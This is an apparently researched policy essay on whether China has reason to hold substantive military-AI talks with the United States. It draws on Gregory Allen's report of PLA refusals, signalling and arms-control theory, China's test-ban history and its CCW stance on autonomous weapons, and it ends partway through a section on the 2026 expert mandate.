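# Does China Have Reason to Hold Substantive Talks with the United States on Military AI?

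## What is the disagreement about China and military AI talks?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for anything from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting, command decisions and weapons. The United States and China have the two leading militaries developing it, and officials of both governments have publicly said that states should discuss its risks. It is much less clear whether China's armed forces want to discuss those risks with their American counterparts. The dispute dates largely from May 2022, when Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, disclosed that the Chinese military had twice turned down a request for such talks.

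Allen had been director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office. He made the disclosure in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He wrote that the Pentagon twice asked the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, for a dialogue on reducing AI risks, and that both times the PLA "refused to allow the topic on the agenda".

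In public, Chinese figures were calling for this kind of diplomacy. Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2020 that the two countries would almost certainly need more rules on AI. Fu Ying, vice chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, published similar appeals. In 2021 China gave a UN forum on weapons a position paper on regulating military AI, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs still cites as proof of its engagement. The calls have continued since the refusals. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman again insisted on human control of all such weapon systems, in remarks published by Xinhua, the state news agency, as *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

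Allen then asked "what incentive does China have to substantively engage?" The United States already publishes a good deal about its efforts to make military AI safe, so Beijing learns much of this without talks. Beijing also already gets credit from other governments and publics for appearing responsible, simply by calling for dialogue, while taking part would add drawbacks. Allen's evidence for that credit is fairly thin. It consists of a self-congratulatory headline in the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, and a passage in a book by an Oxford AI researcher who found China's diplomacy encouraging. But the argument works even if the credit is small, as long as calling for dialogue has no drawbacks for Beijing.

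### One witness

Allen's article gives no dates or forum for the two requests, no names of Chinese officers and no reason from the PLA. Allen was well placed to know, and wrote that the exchange was unclassified although the US government had not acknowledged it. In January 2023 Allen repeated the claim to Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *China + AI = Military Advantage?*, saying "the Chinese always refused that overture". This adds no independent support because both accounts come from Allen.

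American officials have since come close to confirming Allen's story but have not done so. The two militaries held defence policy talks by video in September 2021, where the Pentagon might have raised AI, but The National Interest's *Can We Get Along?* pointed out that the Pentagon's summary did not list the topics. The summary therefore neither supports nor contradicts Allen. In *What the Pentagon Thinks About Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, answered Chinese professions of concern about AI with "Those are good words; actions matter more" and said the Pentagon would welcome direct engagement. Her wording suggests that no talks were under way, but she did not mention any refusal. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the Chinese as inherently sceptical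 of American risk-reduction proposals.

The closest China came to a reply was on 30 November 2023, when a reporter asked Wu Qian, the defence ministry's spokesman, about press reports that the two countries might agree to limit unsupervised military AI. According to PLA Daily's *Defence Ministry: Jointly Regulate the Development of Military AI* (2023), Wu discussed China's UN papers and its Global AI Governance Initiative, and offered closer exchanges with all parties. He neither confirmed nor denied that the PLA had turned the Pentagon down.

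It is also hard to read much into the refusals because the PLA was refusing nearly everything. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, tried and failed three times to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang, one of China's most senior officers (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). Between 2021 and mid-2023, China declined or ignored more than a dozen Pentagon requests, according to an unnamed US defence official in The Jerusalem Post's *China's snub of US military leader highlights escalation risk*. Chinese spokesmen blamed Washington. Wu cited "constant U.S. provocations and containment" (The Washington Times, 2021), and in December 2024 a successor blamed the obstacles entirely on the American side and added that military exchanges are not for show (Tencent News' *The MND on China-US Military Exchanges* has the exchange in both languages).

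The two refusals probably happened. Allen had access, nobody appears to have denied the account, and it fits how the PLA was behaving at the time. It is much less certain that they reflect the PLA's view of AI in particular, since the PLA was declining most invitations and would have declined this one too.

### Why two rivals might talk about it

Most military AI is a long way from the "killer robot". Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology went through 343 PLA equipment contracts and found seven areas of AI spending, which Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, listed for a US congressional commission:

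- intelligent and autonomous vehicles
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
- predictive maintenance and logistics
- information and electronic warfare
- simulation and training
- command and control
- automated target recognition

An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it, would use a few of these. A maintenance program that predicts engine failures is also military AI, but foreign governments have little reason to worry if it malfunctions.

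A military is usually content for a rival's equipment to fail. Allen's case for talks rests on an exception, a failure that makes the rival believe it is under attack. Suppose China has an early-warning system in which a machine-learning model sifts sensor data for signs of incoming missiles. A pattern unlike anything in its training data causes the model to report a surprise American strike that isn't happening. Chinese commanders have little time to check, so they launch what they believe is a counterattack. Washington sees an unprovoked first strike, and a real war begins. Allen told Schneider and Zhang that Cold War equipment faults had already led people to believe mistakenly that they were under attack.

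In Allen's scenario, the Pentagon cannot remove the danger by perfecting its own systems, because the fault lies in someone else's. Beijing would be in the same position if the faulty system were American, so each side has a reason to care how the other tests its software. The disaster can also occur with a person in charge throughout, since the commander who gives the order is acting on a false report. Stokes lists such bad inputs to decisions among the main risks, along with shorter time for leaders to decide. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but a promise of that kind of control would not by itself prevent this scenario.

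The scenario is hypothetical. Jacob Stokes found little open evidence in early 2024 that the PLA had fielded specific AI systems, and he expected Chinese leaders to hesitate to use AI in strategic decisions. By 2026, US forces had used AI in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran, while the PLA's ambitions remained untested, as Stokes and Daniel Remler noted in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. In the unofficial dialogue behind Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, American and Chinese experts agreed that the chances of an incident grow as both militaries add AI systems.

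### Who can speak for China?

Part of the gap between what China says and what the PLA does comes from their separate chains of command. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, whose Central Military Commission commands it, while the foreign ministry belongs to the government. Xi heads both hierarchies, but they are separate below him, so a promise from one does not automatically bind the other.

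The foreign ministry does most of the public talking, especially at the United Nations. Allen complains that it cannot speak with authority for the PLA, which has revealed little about what limits on AI it would accept. The defence ministry is only partly the right body to approach. It holds the press conferences and its minister meets foreign counterparts, but the Commission commands the forces, which is presumably why Austin kept asking for Xu, a Commission vice chairman. For working-level talks with the Pentagon, the PLA uses the Commission's Office for International Military Cooperation, whose deputy director led the Chinese side at the January 2024 round, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024). That office would be the natural place to start if the PLA wanted to discuss AI.

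None of these military bodies has led the official AI talks. When the two governments met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation came from the Party's foreign affairs office and five ministries and agencies, including the foreign and science ministries, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The statement lists no PLA or defence ministry officials. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, with no one from the Pentagon. A few weeks later the two defence ministers met in Singapore and did not discuss military AI, according to Wang's *Can US and China overcome mutual mistrust*. The report does not show which of them left it out.

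By autumn 2026 discussion of AI had moved to economic officials. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described a September session in New York as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Officers from the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to work on crisis communication. The Chinese defence ministry's summary, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), mentions misunderstanding and miscalculation but not AI. On the public record, then, AI was being discussed by economic officials, who do not command forces, and not by the officers working on crisis communication.

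Scholars and retired officials fill some of the gap in government (Track 1) talks by holding unofficial (Track 2) talks. Allen favours Track 2 talks but warns against treating a participant's view as the PLA's, even though some of the Chinese academics who attend are serving generals.

### A scale for the record, and two hypotheses

"Talks" can mean anything from a speech to a treaty, and much of the disagreement over China's sincerity arises because people mean different things by the word. The table lists five steps, from least to most demanding. The last two columns show what we would expect to see at each step if Beijing wants only the reputation for wanting talks, and what we would expect if it has a real interest in what talks could achieve.

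| Step | What counts | Reputation only | Real interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Public call | An official urges talks or restraint in a speech, paper or press conference | Frequent, for wide audiences | Also frequent |
| 2. Official meeting | Officials of both governments meet with military AI on the agenda | Possible, with diplomats or economic officials | PLA officers take part |
| 3. Shared statement | Both governments publicly accept the same words | Possible if the words require no new conduct | Likely, and experts follow it up |
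| 4. Practical measure in use | A hotline, advance notice or exchange of test information operates | Announced, then idle | Works, even when relations are bad |
| 5. Verifiable limit | A duty restricts what forces may build or do, and the other side can check | None | Uncertain, because software is hard to inspect |

The definitions are deliberately strict. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent announced that both wanted humans involved in any major military action. In Xinhua's account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) printed alongside his, Xi spoke only of keeping AI under human control. Because the two accounts differ, they do not count as a shared statement. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade,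 SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent's remarks of 10 November left open whether it was running. The channel does not reach the fourth step until it is running. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' endorsement without capable agencies to support it "produces a channel rather than a process".

Substantive dialogue here means that officials with authority over the armed forces exchange information or accept duties they would not otherwise have. It can begin at an official meeting if those officials attend, but governments can issue a shared statement without any substantive dialogue.

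The first and last rows of the table do little to distinguish the hypotheses. Both hypotheses fit a stream of public calls. The lack of a verifiable limit would be weak evidence that Beijing is not in earnest, since, as Sullivan observes, counting algorithms is very different from counting missiles. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* (2024), Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, who do want talks, expected voluntary transparency and crisis communication to be possible but thought agreement on arms control unlikely in the short term. The middle rows hold the evidence that would separate the hypotheses, namely whether PLA officers attend and whether a practical measure keeps working out of public view.

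Even there, some of the evidence will be ambiguous. A government that wants talks may still reject a particular offer because a rival made it. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* raises this as one possible reason for China's caution in 2023 over a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons. Each hypothesis may also be true of different people. Diplomats could be sincere about rules that the PLA does not intend to discuss, and Allen told Schneider and Zhang that it is hard to know when one part of the Chinese state is not talking to another.

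The same scale applies to Washington, whose officials and advisers also see the value of getting credit for being willing to talk. Allen argued that if the PLA never agreed to talk, the world should at least see which side was refusing. Hicks offered direct engagement in a newspaper article, which was a public call, the first step on the scale. Michael Depp, one of the analysts whose reactions to the article CNAS (2023) collected, thought its openness to China was mostly a way of reassuring America's partners. Stokes and Remler, arguing for talks three years later, saw an advantage in Washington looking responsible if China withdrew or grandstanded.

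## How can a state gain from calling for talks it does not want?

Allen assumes that other governments and publics give China credit for asking for talks. It isn't obvious why they would, since a government that dreads talks can ask for them as easily as one that wants them. A careful listener should therefore learn little from the request. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s. Their work suggests a few ways a state can still gain from statements that are this easy to make, and it also gives a reason why a state might turn down talks that would make it safer.

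### Words that cost nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message about it. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both, and the two want somewhat different actions. In equilibrium, when neither could do better by changing course alone, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in. The closer the two sides' preferences, the narrower the ranges can be and the more the receiver learns. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one.

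An example with invented figures shows who gains. Suppose a government's seriousness about talks can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Other governments want to give it exactly the goodwill it deserves. The government wants 0.1 more than it deserves, and each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the goodwill given and the amount it wants. The most informative equilibrium then has two messages, divided at 0.3. Every government above 0.3 says that it wants talks, and the others respond with 0.65, the average for that group. A government at 0.35 therefore gets nearly twice the goodwill it deserves, while one at 0.95 gets much less than it deserves. If the government wanted 0.25 or more above what it deserved, the others would learn nothing from its words and would ignore them.

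A half-hearted government can therefore gain by sounding the same as earnest ones, which lose because listeners discount their calls. In the model, one public statement can also have different effects on different audiences. A government whose wishes lie close to Beijing's can reasonably believe more of what Beijing says than Washington can. Real audiences are probably easier to impress than the model's, who know the speaker's motives and allow for them. Someone who reads one headline about China urging restraint has little reason to consider China's motives.

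Most models of communication assume either that a speaker may stay silent but cannot lie, or that lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies the case where speakers can lie but face a penalty for it. They still exaggerate, but listeners can learn more from them than if lying carried no penalty. For a state that calls for talks and then avoids them, the main penalty is the risk of being exposed. Allen's disclosure in 2022 was an attempt to impose that penalty.

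### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is an act too burdensome for a state without serious intentions to imitate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public threat or promise that will bring them trouble at home if they fail to follow through, or they can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a troop mobilisation. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war, and they never bluff with either kind of signal.

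Later work made that last result less secure. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that a state pays for mobilisation whatever happens, and that mobilisation also raises its chance of winning a war. When a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. Even an expensive gesture is therefore imperfect evidence of what a government intends.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied Fearon's distinction to institutions, which might change what states do by creating commitments or by serving as costly signals. Military AI offers few easy ways to do either. Fearon's first mechanism depends on a domestic audience that punishes a broken promise, but few people in China seem likely to turn on their leaders because the PLA failed to brief the Pentagon, and American voters would hardly notice a broken promise either. Sunk costs look more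 promising, because if the PLA sent officers who run its software tests to explain those tests to Americans, it would give away information it could not take back.

This step would also be hard for a sincere government. Taking it would be evidence of sincerity only if insincere governments found it harder. A PLA that wanted fewer accidents but feared espionage might balk at the same step as a PLA that wanted only good publicity.

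### Why being checked is dangerous

That fear is central to the best-developed explanation of why rivals so seldom limit their weapons. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should be able to agree on whatever outcome their arming would produce and save the money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they rarely do because letting the other side check compliance reveals too much. It finds the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can always prove its honesty by allowing such checks.

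In their model, state B could arm in secret and state A could respond with war or an arms build-up of its own. Alternatively, A could offer B better terms in return for not arming. In the simplest case, where A relies on its own spies and satellites, B keeps such a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that A notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, which is also the most A can offer B and later take away. G is what B would gain from having the new weapon rather than being caught, k is what arming costs, and δ discounts the future. The left side is B's possible loss from cheating, weighted by the chance that A finds out. The right side is B's expected gain.

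Better monitoring raises τ and makes the left side larger. If monitoring had no side effects, A and B could always find a level that let them ban even a very tempting weapon. But inspectors who check a base for forbidden missiles also learn how to attack the base. As inspections become more thorough, A learns more, until A would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. A deal needs inspections thorough enough to catch B cheating but limited enough to keep B safe, and sometimes no level meets both conditions.

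Their starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials read the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

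The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s were more successful because they needed no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see it. Limits on aircraft failed because civilian factories could switch to bombers, and Britain would not accept the inspections needed to tell civilian from military production. The British feared that foreigners would discover the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it.

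The trade-off can also ease. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the second round, the Americans suggested inspecting a single production facility, with a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987. This case supports the theory, although part of the change was political. Soviet leaders concluded that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. Coe and Vaynman treat domestic politics as secondary, but it looks fairly important here.

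Military AI looks hard to limit on most of these comparisons. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because ships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. A targeting model is more like a cyber weapon than a warship. They also expect the problem to be worse for a state that controls its press and keeps the relevant work inside military facilities, which describes China better than the United States.

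The danger of exposure explains why states refuse to let others check restrictions on weapons. But a hotline needs no inspectors, and officers can describe in general terms how they test software without opening a laboratory. The danger is therefore a good reason for Beijing to refuse a verifiable limit on its AI systems, but a much weaker reason to refuse a meeting. It also makes a refusal less revealing than outsiders tend to think, since Iraq behaved like a guilty state when it had little left to hide.

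A state can also want talks without wanting safety. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) separated the technical problem of making an agreement enforceable from the question of why adversaries negotiate. On the second question, Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identified disarmament, stability and advantage as three purposes. Policymakers have usually pursued several together, as Richard Nixon's administration did in negotiating the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A government that rejects one invitation may therefore be holding out for talks on subjects where the other side has more to give up.

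### How image led China to sign a test ban

Reputation can matter more than the theory described so far suggests. In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, asked why China became active in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000, even where taking part did not serve its material power. He distinguished material interest from three social processes: mimicking, in which newcomers copy how others behave in an unfamiliar setting; social influence, in which officials care about the group's approval or disapproval; and persuasion, in which they come to believe something new.

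The main case for social influence is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which governments negotiated in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), described how pressure on China built up. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had informally stopped testing, though France resumed for a few months. After the last French test, in January 1996, China was the only country still testing while the negotiators finished their work. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, protested formally. Beijing cited the appeals of the many states without nuclear weapons when it explained its decision to stop.

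China's earlier statements also limited its options. The treaty could have permitted very small explosions, but China had argued for "zero yield", or no explosions at all. When President Clinton adopted that position in 1995, Beijing "had no public option but to embrace the decision", according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, which also mentioned some internal problems over it. Arguing for zero yield had no drawback for China in the negotiations until the United States agreed and China was bound by its own position.

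The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. China signed despite what Gill and Medeiros called "deep reservations" in its military-scientific community. It was the first time China had agreed in a multilateral treaty to verifiable limits on its own weapons.

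The landmine case is similar. In 1996 China accepted a revised protocol that set new standards to make anti-personnel mines less dangerous to civilians. Ambrosetti (2010), reviewing *Social States*, noted that the Chinese military lost out in both cases, since it wanted to complete its nuclear programme and made good money selling mines. Diplomats looked for compromises that would spare China condemnation and protect its image as a responsible power.

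Image may not have been China's only reason to stop testing and sign the treaty. Japan had also applied financial pressure by suspending grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995. After China stopped testing and signed, the two governments began negotiating a loan package of about $5.3 billion. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, which gives a Chinese account, mentions a desire to "meet the trend of the modern world", but also China's long-standing support for nuclear disarmament and its need for peaceful surroundings in which to develop its economy. Ambrosetti doubted that reputation can be separated so neatly from material power, because officials with a good reputation can use it to obtain resources, and powerful states help decide whom others condemn. Johnston's evidence also has limits. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, observed that it came largely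 from anonymous interviews conducted between 1996 and 2001, on a subject that the Chinese government keeps very secret.

It is probably impossible to know exactly how much concern for its image influenced China's decision to accept a real restriction that its weapons establishment disliked. The more modest conclusion that concern for image was one reason is easier to defend. A state can therefore want credit and still accept duties.

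The restriction had weaknesses. Two decades later neither China nor the United States had ratified the treaty, as ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, noted. *The Return of Nuclear Testing* (Alam and Singh, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US arms control official, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and trying to conceal it. The accusation comes from a rival government and doesn't settle the matter. If it is true, concern for image stopped the tests that others could easily see but not a hidden one. That would be a bad sign for military AI, where very little is visible from outside.

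### A worked example

The arguments fit into a small calculation. All the numbers in it are invented, and only their order matters.

Suppose a state gains 3 in reputation by calling for talks. Real talks would add 4 by reducing the risk of accidental war and subtract 5 by exposing information about its forces. If the state calls for talks and avoids them, it gets 3. If it calls for talks and engages, it gets 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so it avoids them. The table shows what happens when one value changes and the others stay the same.

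| What changes | Call and avoid | Call and engage | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3 | 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 | Avoid |
| Exposure of the gap between words and conduct cuts the credit for avoiding to 1 | 1 | 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 | Engage |
| Risk reduction is worth 6 | 3 | 3 + 6 − 5 = 4 | Engage |
| The rival withholds information worth 2 unless talks happen | 3 | 3 + 4 − 5 + 2 = 4 | Engage |

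In the first row, the state earns 3 in credit whether or not it engages, so its decision depends on whether the benefit of engaging (4) exceeds the harm (5). The credit explains why a state calls for talks. To explain why the state avoids them, Allen's argument also needs engaging to do the state more harm than good. If talks would do Beijing more good than harm, it would have a reason to attend however much credit it had already collected.

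The state engages if the credit for avoiding talks falls below 2, if risk reduction rises above 5, or if information available only at the talks is worth more than 1. The third condition concerns Allen's remark that Beijing can already read much of what the Pentagon publishes about AI safety. Information the state gets either way adds equally to both options, so it does not affect the choice. Withholding information would also work against Washington's interest in Chinese systems that do not malfunction.

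Reducing the harm from exposure also makes engaging the better choice. If careful design of the talks cuts that harm from 5 to 3, engaging is worth 4 and avoiding is still worth 3. The sensor and the single inspection site did roughly this in the missile negotiations of the 1980s.

The choice in the table is easy to flip because the starting values are close together. If the exposure cost were 9 instead of 5, engaging would be worth −2, and none of the three changes would be enough alone to make it the better choice. All three together would be just enough, with engaging worth 2 and avoiding worth 1.

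The example also leaves out a third option, which may be the most realistic. A state can attend without engaging, by sending diplomats who have no authority over the armed forces. Suppose a state that does this keeps its full credit of 3 and loses 0.5 to time and awkwardness, for a payoff of 2.5. If critics expose the gap between the state's words and its conduct, avoiding talks has a payoff of 1 and engaging has a payoff of 2, so hollow attendance is the best choice. Embarrassment can therefore get a state to attend, but it leads to substantive talks only if outsiders can tell a real exchange from an empty one. The other two changes hold up better when this option is included. A state gets the 6 in reduced risk only from talks that actually reduce risk. Withheld information also works, provided that the rival shares it only with officials who bring something in return. If the rival shares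 it with any delegation, the payoff from hollow attendance rises to 4.5.

The United States faces the same calculation, because it would also reveal something by holding talks. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* observed in 2024 that both governments wanted other countries to see them talking, and expected both to continue offering "lip service to dialogue".

### More than one player in Beijing

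The calculation's weakest assumption is that a state has a single set of preferences. In Johnston's cases, the people who earned the credit and the people who made the sacrifices for it worked in different institutions. Gill and Medeiros found that the Chinese debate over the test ban split roughly between a political camp and a military one. If the 3 falls mostly on the foreign ministry and the 5 mostly on the PLA, the outcome depends on who decides and whose estimate of the 5 the leaders believe. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union's interests changed less than its leaders' willingness to accept the generals' account of them.

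Talks can also change a state's preferences. China joined the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980 with little experience of disarmament work. The pace and complexity of the negotiations forced the foreign ministry to train specialists, who copied the working methods of their foreign counterparts. According to Ambrosetti, these specialists eventually took the lead in coordinating policy among ministries, competing with the army and the nuclear weapons establishment. By then some officials' careers depended on China continuing to take part. In 1997 the foreign ministry created a department for arms control, while the ministry and the rest of the government were shrinking.

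Something similar happened with defence white papers, which are public statements of military policy. China issued one on arms control in 1995, partly because its neighbours were urging everyone in the region to publish them. It contained little that was new, but foreign governments received it more warmly than Chinese officials had expected, and diplomats began asking for a fuller one. Gill and Medeiros reported that PLA officers led the drafting of the 1998 paper, which covered much more ground, although it too disclosed little new information. Credit for a fairly empty gesture had encouraged China to make a slightly more substantial one. Credit has no such effect in the worked example, where the payoffs stay fixed however often the state plays.

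The evidence for outright persuasion is weaker. Johnston's main case is the ASEAN Regional Forum, a body for discussing security in Asia, whose cooperative approach is supposed to have won over Chinese officials. Ambrosetti thought Johnston had not ruled out a simpler explanation, that Chinese leaders wanted a counterweight to American pressure. Opponents of cooperation also learn. In a working paper on how international institutions mobilise domestic supporters of compliance, discussed on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013), Stephen Chaudoin argued that groups that stand to lose from compliance will resist it.

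It is also unclear how far findings from the 1990s apply to China under Xi. Project Syndicate argued that Party leaders see talks on AI as too important to leave to technical experts, and that these experts and technology executives have had less say since the 2021–22 crackdown on the industry. If so, specialists now have less chance to change Chinese policy from below, as they once did. But a leader with that much control can also overrule the military more easily if he comes to think its secrecy protects the wrong things.

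Johnston's counter-cases help show when concern for image has an effect. China accepted the landmine protocol in 1996, yet refused to sign the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines outright, and it resisted condemnation over human rights. Ambrosetti noted that campaigners and sympathetic governments had moved the Ottawa negotiations outside the usual diplomatic forums. China felt the criticism less there. On the test ban, by contrast, the criticism came from developing countries whose good opinion Beijing valued, in a forum whose rules it accepted, and concerned explosions that everyone knew about. The landmine protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the same UN forum in which governments now discuss autonomous weapons.

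## What has China backed and refused in multilateral forums?

The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. For much of that time, China sounded more supportive of a new treaty than the United States, which thought one premature. But China proposed definitions that would exclude almost every real weapon from the treaty.

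### A ban on use but not on development

At the convention's review conference in December 2016, China backed a binding protocol on autonomous weapons and named the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model. In April 2018 its delegation said it wanted to negotiate a short protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It then explained that the ban would cover use but not development.

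The laser protocol works the same way. It bars member states from using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not from researching or producing them. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would let the PLA build, test and store them.

Elsa Kania, an American specialist on PLA technology, described China's position in 2018 as strategic ambiguity. She noted that the Chinese air force was publicising a contest for drone swarms at about the time China's diplomats were proposing the ban. A ban on use alone isn't necessarily insincere, though the timing looks bad. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but let states make them, and many kept stocks in case an enemy broke the rule. Governments agreed on a full ban only in the 1990s. A government that cannot see what its rivals are developing has a similar reason to continue its own programme. China's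 proposal would also have restricted its forces more than the American position at the time, which was to have no new treaty.

### Five features that rarely occur together

China listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons in a 2018 paper, and in a 2022 paper it used the same five to define the "unacceptable" weapons it would ban. It would regulate the rest and allow them as long as people had an appropriate part in their use. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, pointed out in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the ban would apply only to weapons with all five features.

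The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, shows how demanding this is. It circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into the source. No operator chooses which radar it attacks, so it fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

| Feature | What China means by it | Does the Harpy have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
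| Full autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Yes, after launch |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes, if the operator cannot recall it |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills and maims whatever the conditions or targets | No, it homes in on radars |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and gains abilities that people did not expect | No |

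The Harpy would therefore remain legal, as would nearly every other weapon that armies now use or are likely to buy. The law of war already forbids weapons that strike without distinguishing between targets, so the fourth feature limits China's ban to weapons that are unlawful anyway. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that kept developing unplanned abilities. China would give up very little by signing such a treaty, so its proposal is weak evidence that it would accept meaningful limits.

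China's proposal looks similar to what many other governments want. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes a two-tier approach, under discussion since 2022, that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and limit the others. China would prohibit fewer weapons than the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people directly. An autonomous weapon that targets soldiers would be illegal under the ICRC's rule even if its operator could switch it off, but legal under China's.

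China often repeats that the weapons it would regulate must stay "always under human control". Mako reads this as allowing a person to supervise a weapon and step in, without having to approve each attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has the same weakness, because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without ruling out any type of weapon. Each military would decide for itself what is appropriate.

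Outsiders also have little way to check. A 1977 treaty obliges China to review whether new weapons are lawful, but China reveals very little about those reviews. The United States never ratified the treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. According to the Lieber Institute article, other major powers are roughly as secretive as China about the autonomous weapons they are building.

### Drones for sale

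Chinese companies were selling drones with autonomous functions while Chinese diplomats were discussing definitions. In a 2019 report on China's AI strategy, Allen described the Blowfish A2, an armed helicopter drone that its maker, Ziyan, advertised as able to carry out combat missions autonomously, including precision strikes. Ziyan had reportedly sold it to the United Arab Emirates and was negotiating with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes.

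This evidence is mostly advertising, and manufacturers exaggerate, so it does not show that any buyer let a Blowfish choose whom to attack. But it suggests that neither Ziyan nor the officials who control China's arms exports saw a conflict with what China was proposing in Geneva. There probably was no conflict under China's definition, because an operator can call such a drone back. A protocol modelled on the laser ban would forbid transfers only of weapons with all five features.

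Like China, Israel has exported such weapons, including the Harpy. Observers disagree on how often these weapons already operate without a person. In November, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. Days later, activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) said that drones able to strike independently had already been used in some conflicts.

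### Who weakened the 2026 mandate?

For 2024 to 2026, the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", in the words SIPRI quotes. This let the experts work on the content without settling whether it would be binding. The experts adopted a report by consensus on 5 September 2026, and the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it three days later. The report describes which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons, requires control and human judgement so that their users comply with the law, and includes measures on risk and accountability.

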